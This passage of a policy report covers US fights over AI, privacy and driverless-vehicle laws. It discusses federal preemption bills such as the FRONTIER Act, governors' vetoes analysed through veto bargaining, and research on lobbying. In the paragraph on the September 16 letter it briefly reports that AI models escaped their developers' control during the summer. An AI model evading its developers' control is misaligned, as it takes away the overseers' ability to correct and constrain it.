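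That argument requires a state law that compels a false answer, and a duty to check hiring software for bias does not obviously do so. A policy statement only explains how the agency interprets the law, and a court can disagree. EPIC told the FTC that the agency had no authority to preempt state law. The FTC's example was already out of date, since Colorado had replaced its Act in May.

### The June draft and the FRONTIER Act

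On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Two more members from each party joined them. Unlike the moratorium, the draft would have imposed federal duties in place of the state laws it overrode. Large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and hire licensed outside auditors.

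In return, the draft would have overridden for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Laws on how people use AI after its release and general laws, such as those on fraud, would have survived. Trahan's office said the draft would displace a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on marking AI-generated content, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized". The draft made no such distinction, so those laws would have been equally unenforceable.

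Bullock, who researches AI law and supports stronger safety rules, thought the federal half of the draft was the best proposal yet and that Congress should still reject it. He had three reasons to prefer federal duties to state ones:

- California lets a company comply with a vague safety framework, and he considers xAI's a bare minimum. The Commerce Department could have set minimum standards.
- Illinois requires audits but has no system for licensing auditors. Developers choose and pay them, so auditors would compete to be undemanding.
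- Washington has far more money and expertise than any state, and needs practice before a crisis.

He objected to the breadth of "specifically regulating", a phrase that no earlier preemption law had used, so nobody could be sure how courts would interpret it. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that a law on companion chatbots might survive as a rule about use, but not if it required a company to train or test the chatbot differently before release.

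Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, ran advertisements in Trahan's home state against a ban on state AI laws. Its president, Brad Carson, said the draft turned the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. Bullock expected most AI safety advocates, and perhaps child-safety groups, to drop their opposition if the sponsors preempted only state laws that the federal duties closely replaced.

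The same six members did roughly that on July 23, when they introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan, the bill would have barred states from placing new obligations on AI developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. The bill would have left in place laws protecting minors, rules for businesses that use AI and states' own purchasing rules.

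The sponsors still used the patchwork argument. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, promised uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Only three states had frontier safety laws by then, and they were very similar, so the sponsors were mainly trying to prevent a future patchwork.

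Narrower preemption did not satisfy the critics. On September 16, ARI (2026) and many other groups asked the Senate for a federal floor instead. The signatories included Encode, Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They cited incidents that summer in which AI models escaped their developers' control. Those incidents had probably made the groups more ambitious than when Bullock wrote.

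On November 19, after Democrats had won control of Congress, Trahan published a summary of a new version with "floor preemption", which would let states keep more protective laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not formally joined this version, although Trahan says the two are still talking. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the July bill has not moved since the House referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced.

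### What would be left of SB 53

The effect of federal preemption on SB 53 would depend heavily on the kind Congress chooses. The table applies three proposals to a very large developer, such as OpenAI. It assumes that the November version of the FRONTIER Act keeps the federal duties in the July bill, because Trahan had not released the new version's full text by the end of November. The July deadlines come from Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026).

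| SB 53 duty | Moratorium (2025) | Ceiling (July 2026) | Floor (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Unenforceable for ten years | Replaced by a federal framework with minimum contents and a yearly audit | Federal minimum applies, and California can ask for more |
| Publish a report on each new model | Unenforceable for ten years | Replaced by a similar federal report | Stands where it asks for more than the federal report |
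| Report incidents within 15 days | Unenforceable for ten years | Replaced by a 72-hour deadline | Gives way to the 72-hour deadline |
| Report within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Unenforceable for ten years | Replaced by the same deadline | Same deadline under both laws |
| Protect whistleblowers | Unclear | Probably survives | Survives |

For a company of this size, the July ceiling would have been stricter than SB 53, the California law it would have replaced. It would have required audits, which SB 53 does not. It would have counted the theft of a model's weights as an incident even if nobody had been harmed. It would also have allowed penalties of up to $1 million per day of a violation, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. California would mainly have lost the ability to pass stricter rules later.

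Some companies would have escaped duties under the July bill, however. For example, SB 53 requires a developer with $600 million in annual revenue that has spent $800 million on AI development in three years to publish a safety framework, because its revenue is above $500 million. The July bill would not have required this, because it applied that duty only to companies that had spent at least $1 billion. California could have filled the gap under a federal floor, as long as a court agreed that its law was more protective, but not under a federal ceiling.

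That comparison will not always be easy, because a state law might cover more companies than the federal one but require less of each. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide which of the two protects people better. The July ceiling also had a drafting problem. It barred states from imposing "new" obligations, so California could have argued that the ceiling did not apply to SB 53, which was already in force, even though the sponsors' summary listed that law as a target.

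The July bill would also have changed enforcement. A state attorney general who opted in could have sued a developer for breaking the federal rules. But once the US attorney general had sued over a violation, no state could have brought its own case over it, and any state case already under way would have had to wait. Californians would therefore have depended partly on how vigorously the federal government pursued its case.

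### The Senate talks, Anthropic's draft and the newest bills

The Senate has been less willing than the House to give up preemption. In September, Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were working on a bill that would make developers responsible for designing their products to prevent catastrophes and let the government block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which draws on a Reuters account sourced to aides and a lobbyist. The senators had not published the bill's text and were still arguing about who should run the safety tests.

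In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it convinced a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Hashim (2026) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it already was. Anthropic told The Next Web that it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it said was "not precise enough".

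The draft surprised people because Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 and was paying to defend state AI laws against other companies' campaigns. A company can prefer a national law and still support state laws while Congress does nothing. But a draft weaker than a bill already before Congress gives that bill's opponents a milder alternative to support, as Senator Keim's bill did for opponents of a stronger privacy bill in Maine.

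Two stronger proposals followed. Neither asks states to give up stricter laws.

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do | Stage on December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, November version | Trahan | License outside organizations to check the largest developers; no binding federal safety standards | Summary published in November |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat | Require approval before a company releases an advanced model | Introduced |
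| SAFE AI Act | Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican | Put government testers inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm their models do to others on their own initiative | Discussion draft |

Maloy is the only Republican formally backing any of the three. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), she said the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states" to write their own safeguards. The White House had opposed her state's AI bill that winter.

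Hashim and colleagues call the absence of preemption in all three bills a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The bills also omit it partly because most of their sponsors are Democrats. Only weeks earlier, the Senate negotiators had wanted to override state laws. From January, a Democratic House can refuse to pass a federal law that bars states from setting stricter rules. But Trump can veto one that sets only minimum standards, and he proposed far lighter rules in his own framework than those in any of these bills.

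A federal floor also gives companies little of what they wanted. Each state could still add its own duties, so a developer would have at least as many laws to follow as before. CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted in support of the July bill, which offered a ceiling in three areas. It has even less reason to support the new version.

Under the federal SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a dangerous model almost immediately, but most of the other duties would take 18 months to begin. In the meantime, developers' binding legal duties would still come mainly from California, New York and Illinois.

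## What vetoes did to the bills

Congress leaves most technology law to the states, so a governor is often the last person who can stop a bill. Between 2023 and 2026, governors vetoed bills on privacy, driverless trucks and AI, including several that had passed by wide margins. Most of the earlier vetoed bills have since become law with changes.

### The bargaining model

Political scientists call this process veto bargaining. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty 2004) describes the basic version for Congress and the president. In this version, Congress passes a bill that the president can sign or veto but not amend. If he vetoes it, existing policy stays in place, so he signs any bill he likes at least as much as existing policy. The same reasoning applies to a governor.

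Suppose the strictness of a law is measured from 0 (no law) to 10, and legislators want 10 while the governor prefers 4. The governor will accept any bill up to 8, because 8 and 0 are both 4 points from what he wants. Legislators who know this will pass a bill at 8.

If companies persuade the governor to prefer 3, he will accept nothing above 6, and the legislators will pass a bill at 6. A one-point change in his preference weakens the law by two points, without a veto.

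If *p* is the level of strictness the governor prefers and *q* is the level under existing policy, the strictest bill he will sign is 2*p* − *q*. Lobbying him makes no difference if legislators only want a bill he would sign anyway. His view also doesn't matter if enough legislators would override his veto.

Vetoes happen when legislators misjudge the governor. Suppose bills are placed on a scale where 0 is no law and higher numbers are stricter, and legislators don't know whether the governor prefers 4 or 3. They can pass a bill at 6, which he would sign either way, or gamble on one at 8, which he would sign only if he prefers 4. The gamble is worthwhile only if they put the chance that he prefers 3 below one in four. If he vetoes the bill, they learn more about his preferences and can pass a milder one next year. He may also veto a bill he prefers to no law, hoping for a better offer. Cameron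 and McCarty expect legislators to try again more often with important bills.

Cameron's *Veto Bargaining* covers presidents who faced a Congress controlled by the other party. Congress made some concession in 80% of the bills it passed again after a veto, according to adambrown.info's reading notes, *Cameron*. The governors who vetoed bills in Vermont and Virginia also faced legislatures controlled by the other party, but Newsom and Hochul vetoed their own party's bills. Placing bills on a single scale of strictness is also a simplification, since a new bill can be milder in one respect and stricter in another.

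### Nine vetoes

| Bill | Votes | Opposition | Governor's main reason | Override | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 316, California, 2023 (drivers in heavy trucks) | Assembly 69–4, Senate 36–2 | Self-driving vehicle and business groups | The DMV already had authority | Not tried | Legislature passed a similar bill |
| AB 2286, California, 2024 (same subject) | Assembly 70–1, Senate 31–3 | Same groups | The DMV was writing rules | Not tried | DMV opened a path to driverless trucks in 2026 |
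| H.121, Vermont, 2024 (privacy) | House 139–3 | Businesses worried about lawsuits and cost | Right to sue, children's design rules, complexity | Failed in Senate | S.71, signed in 2026 |
| SB 1047, California, 2024 (frontier AI) | Assembly 48–16, Senate 30–9 | OpenAI, Meta, investors, trade groups | Covered only the largest models and ignored how people used them | Not tried | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
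| HB 2094, Virginia, 2025 (high-risk AI) | Narrow in both chambers | Advocates of faster AI development | Burden on small companies | Veto stood | A separate law on AI audits |
| SB 7, California, 2025 (AI at work) | Senate 28–9 | Business groups | Notices and restrictions too broad | Not tried | SB 947, signed in 2026 |
| AB 1064, California, 2025 (children's chatbots) | Passed both chambers | Critics of its rules on accuracy | Might amount to a ban for minors | Not tried | SB 1119, signed in 2026 |
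| AB 1542, California, 2026 (sensitive data) | Assembly 42–19, Senate 31–4 | California Chamber of Commerce, advertising groups | "A step too far" | Not tried | Too recent |
| Accuracy warnings, New York, 2026 | Nearly unanimous | Technology trade groups, Netflix, film studios | Too broad, and might violate free speech | Not tried | Sponsor wants a compromise in 2027 |

Overriding a California governor's veto takes the votes of 27 of 40 senators (California State Senate, *Governor's Vetoes*, 2025) and 54 of 80 Assembly members. They have 60 days to act, not counting joint recesses (California State Assembly, 2024). Newsom vetoed AB 2286, SB 1047 and AB 1542 after legislators had finished their work for the year, so they would have had to return to Sacramento to override him.

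### Virginia's bill on high-risk AI

Virginia's HB 2094 took much the same approach as Colorado's 2024 AI Act. Developers would have had to try to prevent discrimination and to disclose the risks and limits of AI used in decisions about education, jobs, financial services, healthcare and legal services. Companies using the systems would have had to adopt a risk management plan or follow a recognized framework, according to IAPP's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill*. The attorney general would have enforced the bill through civil penalties, according to Reed Smith's *Veto means no new AI regulation for the data center capital*. Davis Polk's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill targeting algorithmic discrimination* notes that observers considered the bill friendlier to business than Colorado's Act.

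Virginia's high-risk AI bill passed narrowly in February 2025, according to Baker Botts' *Virginia Governor Vetoes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill*. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on March 24. He argued that it would burden start-ups and cost AI developers nearly $30 million, according to National Law Review's *Virginia's Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025). That is a modest sum for the industry, though small firms would have found their share harder to absorb. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Virginia Governor Vetoes High-Risk AI Bill* points to another possible reason, Republican leaders' preference for deregulating AI, which had become federal policy two months earlier.

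Virginia has since adopted a system of state-recognized AI audits, according to WilmerHale, but that is a different kind of law.

### Firing by software

California's SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", would have limited employers' use of AI in discipline, firing and scheduling, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act*. The Senate gave it final approval 28 to 9, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. In his veto letter, quoted in Crowell's *California SB 947 No Robo Bosses Act*, he objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools" and to restrictions he considered too broad.

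Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat, introduced a revised bill, SB 947, less than four months later. It required employers to notify workers only after using the software and listed the banned uses more precisely. But it kept the central rule that an employer may not rely solely on software to discipline or fire someone. The California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment (2026) noted that the rule also covered "deactivation", which is how app-based companies usually dismiss a driver.

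If a warehouse's software flags a worker as too slow and recommends firing her, SB 947 requires a manager to review the case and find support for the decision. The company must also tell her that it used AI, and she can ask to see the data, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office.

The California Chamber of Commerce still led the opposition, complaining of "overly broad definitions". The final votes were 53 to 14 in the Assembly and 28 to 10 in the Senate, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. Senate support was almost the same as for SB 7, but the text had changed, and Newsom signed the bill on September 30, 2026. He was also finishing his last regular session and signed several other bills that unions wanted, though not all of them, as CalMatters' *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* (2026) reported.

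### Chatbots for children

In the same month as SB 7, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill to limit minors' access to companion chatbots. He wrote that it might unintentionally lead to a "total ban" for minors, according to StateScoop. Critics told Axios that the bill would also have required chatbots to give accurate answers, leaving companies and regulators to decide what was true (*California's next AI chatbots fight*, 2025). PYMNTS (2025) attributed the veto to fear that technology companies would leave the state, but the passage it quoted from Newsom's message was about preparing young people for a world full of AI.

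California Governor Gavin Newsom did accept some regulation of chatbots. In 2025 he signed SB 243, a milder bill on companion chatbots by Senator Steve Padilla, and promised to develop a children's bill for 2026 that built on it, but Axios found it unclear what changes would satisfy him.

The governor signed SB 1119 in September 2026. It lets minors use companion chatbots, but it also requires audits and creates a right to sue over harm to children, both of which companies usually resist. In this case he seems to have objected mainly to keeping children off the products, and he accepted strict duties for the companies that offer them.

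### Sensitive data

Assemblymember Chris Ward's AB 1542 would have banned businesses from selling or sharing sensitive personal information, such as health data and precise location. Critics mainly objected that the ban applied even if the consumer agreed, as CalChamber (2026) told a Senate committee in June. The Assembly passed the bill 42 to 19 in May, with 19 members not voting, and the Senate passed it 31 to 4 in August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1542* (2026).

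MediaPost's *Ad Groups Seek Veto Of California Bill Restricting Sale Of Sensitive Data* (2026) reported that by September 2, advertising groups were asking Newsom for a veto. In the letter in Network Advertising Initiative's *AB 1542* (2026), a trade association of nearly 80 advertising technology companies argued mainly that location-based advertising paid for free apps and that a ban would favor the largest platforms. The second argument is a good one, because a company that collects location data itself and sells advertising space doesn't need to give the data to anyone, while a small app usually relies on outside partners. But legislators could address this by restricting the platforms too.

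The association proposed requiring consent before companies process sensitive data, as Virginia does, which would still strengthen California's law.

Newsom said the "categorical ban" went too far, according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*. CalChamber (2026) called the bill a "categorical prohibition" in an earlier floor alert to legislators. The similar wording is weak evidence that CalChamber influenced Newsom, since "categorical" is an obvious word for a ban without exceptions.

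Other states have gone further than California. Consumer Reports' *California governor vetoes bill banning the sale of sensitive consumer data* lists Connecticut, Delaware, New Jersey and Virginia as having banned or heavily restricted some of these sales in 2026, after Maryland and Oregon. Virginia is now stricter than California on this point, although its privacy law began as an Amazon lobbyist's draft.

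### Warnings about false answers

In 2024 Meta's chatbot invented sexual harassment allegations against several New York legislators. Two of them, Assemblymember Clyde Vanel and Senator Kirsten Gonzalez, responded with a bill requiring generative AI systems to display a clear notice that their output "may be inaccurate". The bill passed almost unanimously in 2026, according to *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026).

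Trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta warned of constitutional problems, and Netflix and the Motion Picture Association also lobbied Governor Hochul. She vetoed the bill on November 20, writing that it took an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" and could cover artistic work that nobody expects to be factual.

Hochul's objection makes sense for a program that generates film scenes, but much less for a chatbot that answers questions. Courts generally let states require short factual disclosures, and ChatGPT already displays a similar warning. Limiting the bill to systems people use for information would probably have solved most of the problem. Vanel thought he had already agreed on flexible wording with the industry, and he hopes to negotiate with Hochul in 2027.

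### Which bills came back

California's AB 3048 would have required browsers and mobile operating systems to offer a setting that tells companies not to sell the user's data. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, objecting that no mobile operating system had such a setting (MultiState, 2024). A year later California imposed the requirement on browsers.

Counting the two truck bills as one, governors vetoed seven of these measures before 2026. Five returned and became law within about two years, but they did not all lose the same amount:

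- SB 947 and the browser law kept their main duty and gave up some of their reach.
- SB 53 dropped SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.
- Vermont's S.71 lost the strict limit on collecting data and the right to sue.
- SB 1119 took a different approach from AB 1064.

These are well-known bills with determined supporters, so they say little about how often an ordinary bill survives a veto.

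Driverless trucks are the clearest exception to the pattern of vetoed bills returning in revised form, because sponsors sent Newsom nearly the same bill twice. The bargaining model assumes that policy stays where it is after a veto, but Newsom's DMV could change California's policy without the legislature, so he had little reason to accept a compromise. HB 2094 doesn't fit the pattern either, because Virginia's audit law is not a revised version of it.

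Sometimes the governor's position changes as well as the bill. When Newsom vetoed AB 1949, a 2024 bill on minors' data, he worried about making businesses distinguish minors from adults when they collect data (Newsom (2024), in *AB 1949 Veto Message*). In 2026 he signed AB 1709, whose ban on addictive features for users under 16 depends on a similar distinction.

### Other reasons for a veto

A vetoed bill may return in a milder form because of lobbying or because the governor found a real drafting fault, so its return does not prove that lobbying caused the veto. Constitutional doubts are just as hard to separate from lobbying, because trade associations raise them and may be right.

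Budget concerns probably explain few of these vetoes, though they explain many others. In 2025 Newsom used the same paragraph about fiscal discipline in his veto messages for bills on hydrogen fuel, medical equipment and forest waste. He also used it when he vetoed SB 274, a bill on license plate data, but only after arguing that the bill would make crimes harder to solve. His main complaint about SB 7 and AB 1064 was that they were too broad.

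National ambition is a less useful explanation for Newsom's vetoes, because it could also explain why he would sign a bill. Commentators have long treated him as a possible presidential candidate, and a candidate might want support from technology donors. He would also want support from unions and parents, and Newsom signed bills for both groups in 2026.

Comparing companies' requests with the text of the next bill would provide better evidence. AB 1542 offers a chance to do this. If legislators introduce a new version that requires consent, they will have adopted the advertising association's proposal, and the veto will have given them a strong reason to do so.

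### Changes made without a veto

Counting vetoes is a poor way to measure the influence of governors or the people who lobby them, even though vetoes are public and governors usually explain them. In the example with the scale, the law fell from 8 to 6 without a veto. Hochul had the RAISE Act rewritten as a condition of signing it, and Connecticut's senators cut back an AI bill in 2025 after Governor Lamont's administration objected.

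Those changes are known because the governors' positions became public, but SB 947 is harder to interpret. In April 2026, the bill would have let workers sue their employers, according to the California Legislature. WilmerHale found that by the end of the session, SB 1119 was the only new AI or privacy law that gave people a right to sue. McNerney may have given up the workers' right to sue to get Newsom's signature, or to win votes from other legislators.

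## How the three fields compare, and how much lobbying explains

Companies wanted different things from governors and legislators in each of the three fields, and they met different opponents.

| | Privacy | Self-driving vehicles | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies needed from states | Nothing, though many wanted a mild law that other states would copy | Permission to operate without a driver | Nothing |
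| Unity among companies | High | Split over who could run driverless fleets, united against city rules | Low on safety laws |
| Usual tactic | Supply or negotiate the text | Promote permissive bills, or ask legislators to defer to a regulator | Oppose the bill, then seek amendments, a veto or federal preemption |
| Organized opposition | Privacy and consumer groups | Unions and some cities | AI safety, child-safety and consumer groups, and sometimes Anthropic |
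| Clause most fought over | Private right of action | Who counts as a manufacturer, and later whether trucks need a driver | Developers' responsibility for harm |
| Public attention | Low outside California | Mostly local, and higher after accidents | Rising quickly |

A company could collect personal data or release an AI model without a state's permission, so it usually lost nothing when a bill failed, but a robotaxi company in New York could not start until the law changed. Industry lobbyists still promoted mild privacy bills, because California's experience had shown that a state might otherwise pass a strict one. AI companies had no mild law to recommend until SB 53, and mostly opposed the bills legislators proposed.

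Most companies that opposed strict privacy bills either sold targeted advertising or bought it, so the bills threatened them in similar ways. GM and Waymo wanted different rules on who could run a fleet of self-driving cars. AI developers differ in whether they publish their models and how much they already spend on safety, so the same legal duty can cost one of them far more than another.

Unions won by wider margins than any other opponents, probably because their members live in many districts and feared for particular jobs. Privacy groups had expertise but few voters to mobilize. Groups that want tougher AI rules now have enough money to keep a steady presence in state capitals, according to PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation*, which summarizes a Politico report of September 2, 2026.

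The most disputed clauses were those that could cost companies the most money, by exposing data collectors to lawsuits, requiring truck companies to keep paying drivers or making AI developers liable for harm. GM's definition of a manufacturer could have shut its rivals out of the market entirely. As for public attention, a chatbot that harms a child makes a clearer news story than a data broker reselling a location record.

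### What money predicts

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), a well-known study of lobbying on 98 federal issues, found that money was a poor predictor of who would win. About 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

*Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007), an earlier paper from the same project, gives the likely reason. The team picked its issues at random, conducted more than 300 interviews and gathered data on more than 1,200 organizations. Business groups had much more money than citizen groups, but the two often worked together, so both sides of a typical dispute had similar resources. Banks, for example, repeatedly failed to stop credit unions from expanding. Credit unions had a small-town image and a sympathetic federal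 regulator, much as truck companies in California had a regulator willing to write rules for them.

Existing policy was also hard to change. In 2000 nearly 100 groups wanted Congress to abolish a tax on phone bills. Nobody organized against them and only two House members voted no, but the Senate kept putting the bill off and the effort failed.

Another study compared the influence of organized groups with that of the public. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page recorded the positions of 30 leading interest groups and ten industries on more than 2,000 policy questions, and found that these positions predicted outcomes much better than public opinion did, according to the Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014). The two studies' findings could both be true, since money may not decide which of two organized sides wins, while organized groups as a whole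 still matter more than the public.

Hojnacki, Berry and other members of Baumgartner's team write that business does well when nobody opposes it, or when its opponents "can't fight every battle". That describes privacy, where a few consumer groups had to follow the companies' lobbyists from state to state. The fight over GM's bill was more like the typical dispute in Washington, because rich companies were on both sides and GM lost in every state but Michigan. The AI disputes have become more like this since Anthropic began paying to defend state laws.

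### Which legislators copy business bills

State legislators have far less help than members of Congress, so companies can also influence them by offering them model bills. By its own count, the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) had 231 bills based on its models enacted by states in 1995. *Who Passes Business's “Model Bills”?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) combines ALEC's internal count for 49 states with a survey of legislators. Its statistical model predicts that a state whose legislators spent the least time on policy would enact 14 ALEC bills, and one whose legislators spent the most would enact about two. The median state enacted three.

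He also examined 1,236 legislators in ten states. Those who led no committees, and so had less staff help, took a predicted 17% of their bills from ALEC, compared with 7% for those with three or more leadership posts. Among the most conservative legislators, the figures were 35% and 10%. He found no clear difference among the most liberal, which suggests that legislators with less help turn to ready-made bills only when they like what the bills do.

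Hertel-Fernandez acknowledges that these are correlations from a single year and that he had no comparable group on the left to study. According to *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues* (Jansa and Garrett, 2015), Mary Kroeger found that legislators with more experience and resources were more likely to introduce ALEC bills, which is hard to reconcile with his result on staff size. Both researchers found that conservative legislators used ALEC bills more, so the effect of ideology is more certain than the effect of a small staff.

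Most bills written by business groups also fail. In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin compared nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from a business lobbying group with state bills from 1995 to 2013. They estimated that legislators had derived 10,370 introduced bills and 1,573 enacted bills from the proposals.

In *Interest Group Influence in Policy Diffusion Networks*, Garrett and Jansa (2015) studied whether states copy from lobbyists or from each other, using laws on self-defense and on insurance coverage for abortion. They scored each pair of texts from 0 to 1 for similarity of wording, then linked each state's law to the earlier text it most resembled. An interest group's model bill was at the center of the resulting network on both subjects. Oklahoma's 2011 self-defense law scored 0.948 against ALEC's model bill.

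Neither subject has much to do with technology. A high score also does not show where an idea began, because a lobbyist can spread a text widely without having invented it. ALEC wrote its self-defense model after Florida had passed a similar law, and Amazon's draft for Virginia used a framework that Washington's legislators had already debated.

Research on lobbying over AI rules is newer and mostly federal. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites Wei and colleagues (2024) among those who consider AI regulation vulnerable to capture, because officials depend on expertise that the regulated companies can best supply. Tran's team tested one version of this idea on 2,664 public comments about 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses contained less evidence than others, while those from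 universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone are probably not how companies capture regulators. Private contact is another possible route, and in Montana it mattered more than public testimony.

### Explanations that compete with lobbying

A state may have reasons other than lobbying to pass a law that companies want. Its legislators may already agree with the companies, fear losing jobs, see real faults in a stricter bill, or prefer to copy a law that another state has tried.

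Legislators' own views matter. *Text as Policy*, a study of 500,000 state bills, found that sponsors with similar ideologies introduced similar text, and that Republicans' bills resembled those of Republicans in other states. Ideology explains Utah's weak privacy law just as well as lobbying does, since a conservative legislature might have wanted a light law anyway. Colorado's AI Act is a better test of lobbying's influence, because its sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, blamed technology companies' money for the weaker law that replaced it. He had changed his mind less about what the state needed than about how much of the original law he could keep.

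Colorado also illustrates the fear of losing employers. Axios' *Three state AI laws we're watching* (2025) called the state a clear example of tech lobbying power and noted that the AI company Palantir is based there. Governor Jared Polis could have worried about losing such companies without being lobbied. But this fear does not seem to decide most bills. California, home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, has some of the strictest AI laws. Maine and Vermont had few technology companies to lose, yet their strong privacy bills failed. In Maryland, GM's bill failed even though its sponsor hoped for a bigger factory.

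A company's response after legislators fix a bill is one test of whether its complaints about the drafting were sincere. Anthropic moved from opposing California's SB 1047 to cautious approval after the state adopted about half of the changes it requested, so its complaints were probably sincere. OpenAI opposed the amended bill, and TechNet later opposed SB 53, which had dropped most of what critics disliked in SB 1047. Maine's second strong privacy bill left out the right to sue and still failed.

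Legislators are drawn to existing texts because other states have tested them and companies already know them. This appeal is hard to separate from lobbying when lobbyists favor the same text, as when Governor Hochul replaced the RAISE Act's wording with California's. In Montana the two conflicted. Lobbyists wanted a text closer to Utah's, but the legislature mostly followed Connecticut's.

The strongest evidence of lobbying's power is that no state's comprehensive privacy law includes a general right to sue. States copying each other's laws cannot fully explain this, because legislators in several states tried to include one. The states also differ in their politics and local industries, but companies opposed a right to sue in almost all of them. On other questions, lobbying explains the wording of state laws better than it explains whether bills pass. Most bills fail with or without opposition,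 but several sponsors have said which changes they made for companies.

### Sponsors who resisted

Montana's part-time legislature was the kind that Hertel-Fernandez found most likely to use business bills. In 1995 it enacted ten ALEC bills, the fifth-highest number in the country. Virginia, which later passed Amazon's privacy draft, enacted the most, with 21. Montana Senator Daniel Zolnikov was a conservative, but he had already tried to pass a stronger privacy bill in 2019, according to Zeng and colleagues, and he resented the suggestion that Montanans deserved less protection than people in other states.

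Delegate Sara Love, who sponsored Maryland's privacy bill, described the lobbying as "death by a thousand cuts", with one group after another asking for its own handful of amendments. She told Davis (2024) that she and her colleagues eventually had had enough and decided, "We're going to pass something that matters."

Determined sponsors did not always succeed. Like Love, Maggie O'Neil, who sponsored Maine's strong bill, told Davis that she had never seen such intense lobbying, and her bill failed. Former Representative Collin Walke of Oklahoma described "procedural chicanery" that stripped back his privacy plan, and Senator Whitney Westerfield of Kentucky had a similar experience. Montana and Maryland show that sponsors can resist lobbying, but looking only at those who succeeded would make resistance seem easier than it is.

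### Why some AI companies support regulation

Companies sometimes lobby for AI laws. They may believe the laws are needed, want to burden their competitors, or hope to prevent something stricter.

Dickinson stresses the second motive. He argues that large technology companies tend to shape the rules meant to constrain them, because they gain a lot from a favorable rule while its costs are spread thinly across the public. Anthropic's critics accuse it of wanting rules that would hurt its competitors. The company replies that its proposals apply only to developers earning more than $500 million a year and would not burden start-ups, PYMNTS reported. That answers the charge about small competitors but not about large ones, which might have to change more than Anthropic would. Engine, a start-up lobby group, argues in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* that rules for the largest models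 also affect the start-ups that build on them.

Anthropic's record fits more than one motive. Its 2024 proposal on liability for catastrophes would have put Anthropic itself at legal risk, which suggests it acted on principle. But its mild 2026 draft of a federal law looks more like an attempt to avoid stricter rules.

OpenAI's change of position is easier to explain. After opposing similar state bills, it endorsed Illinois's SB 315, which requires outside audits from 2028. Engine reports that OpenAI described this as a kind of "reverse federalism", in which a few large states set the national standard. A third law like California's and New York's would add relatively little to OpenAI's obligations, and OpenAI's support could help persuade other states to copy the same text instead of writing a stricter one.

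### Public opinion and what industry groups can still stop

In May 2025 legislators thought the industry was winning. Delegate Michelle Maldonado, whose AI bill Virginia's governor had just vetoed, told Pluribus News that there was "lots of coordinated effort" to block state bills (*AI regulation faces mounting hurdles*).

By September 2026 some state lawmakers saw better prospects for AI bills. "The landscape has changed dramatically," said Doug Fiefia of Utah, who had beaten a state senator backed by Leading the Future. He planned to revive an AI bill he had dropped under pressure. Senator Katie Fry Hester of Maryland, whose bills on high-risk AI and companion chatbots had stalled amid industry opposition, expected a children's chatbot bill to do better in 2027. PYMNTS also reported that lobbyists were asking for consistent state laws more often than for no state laws.

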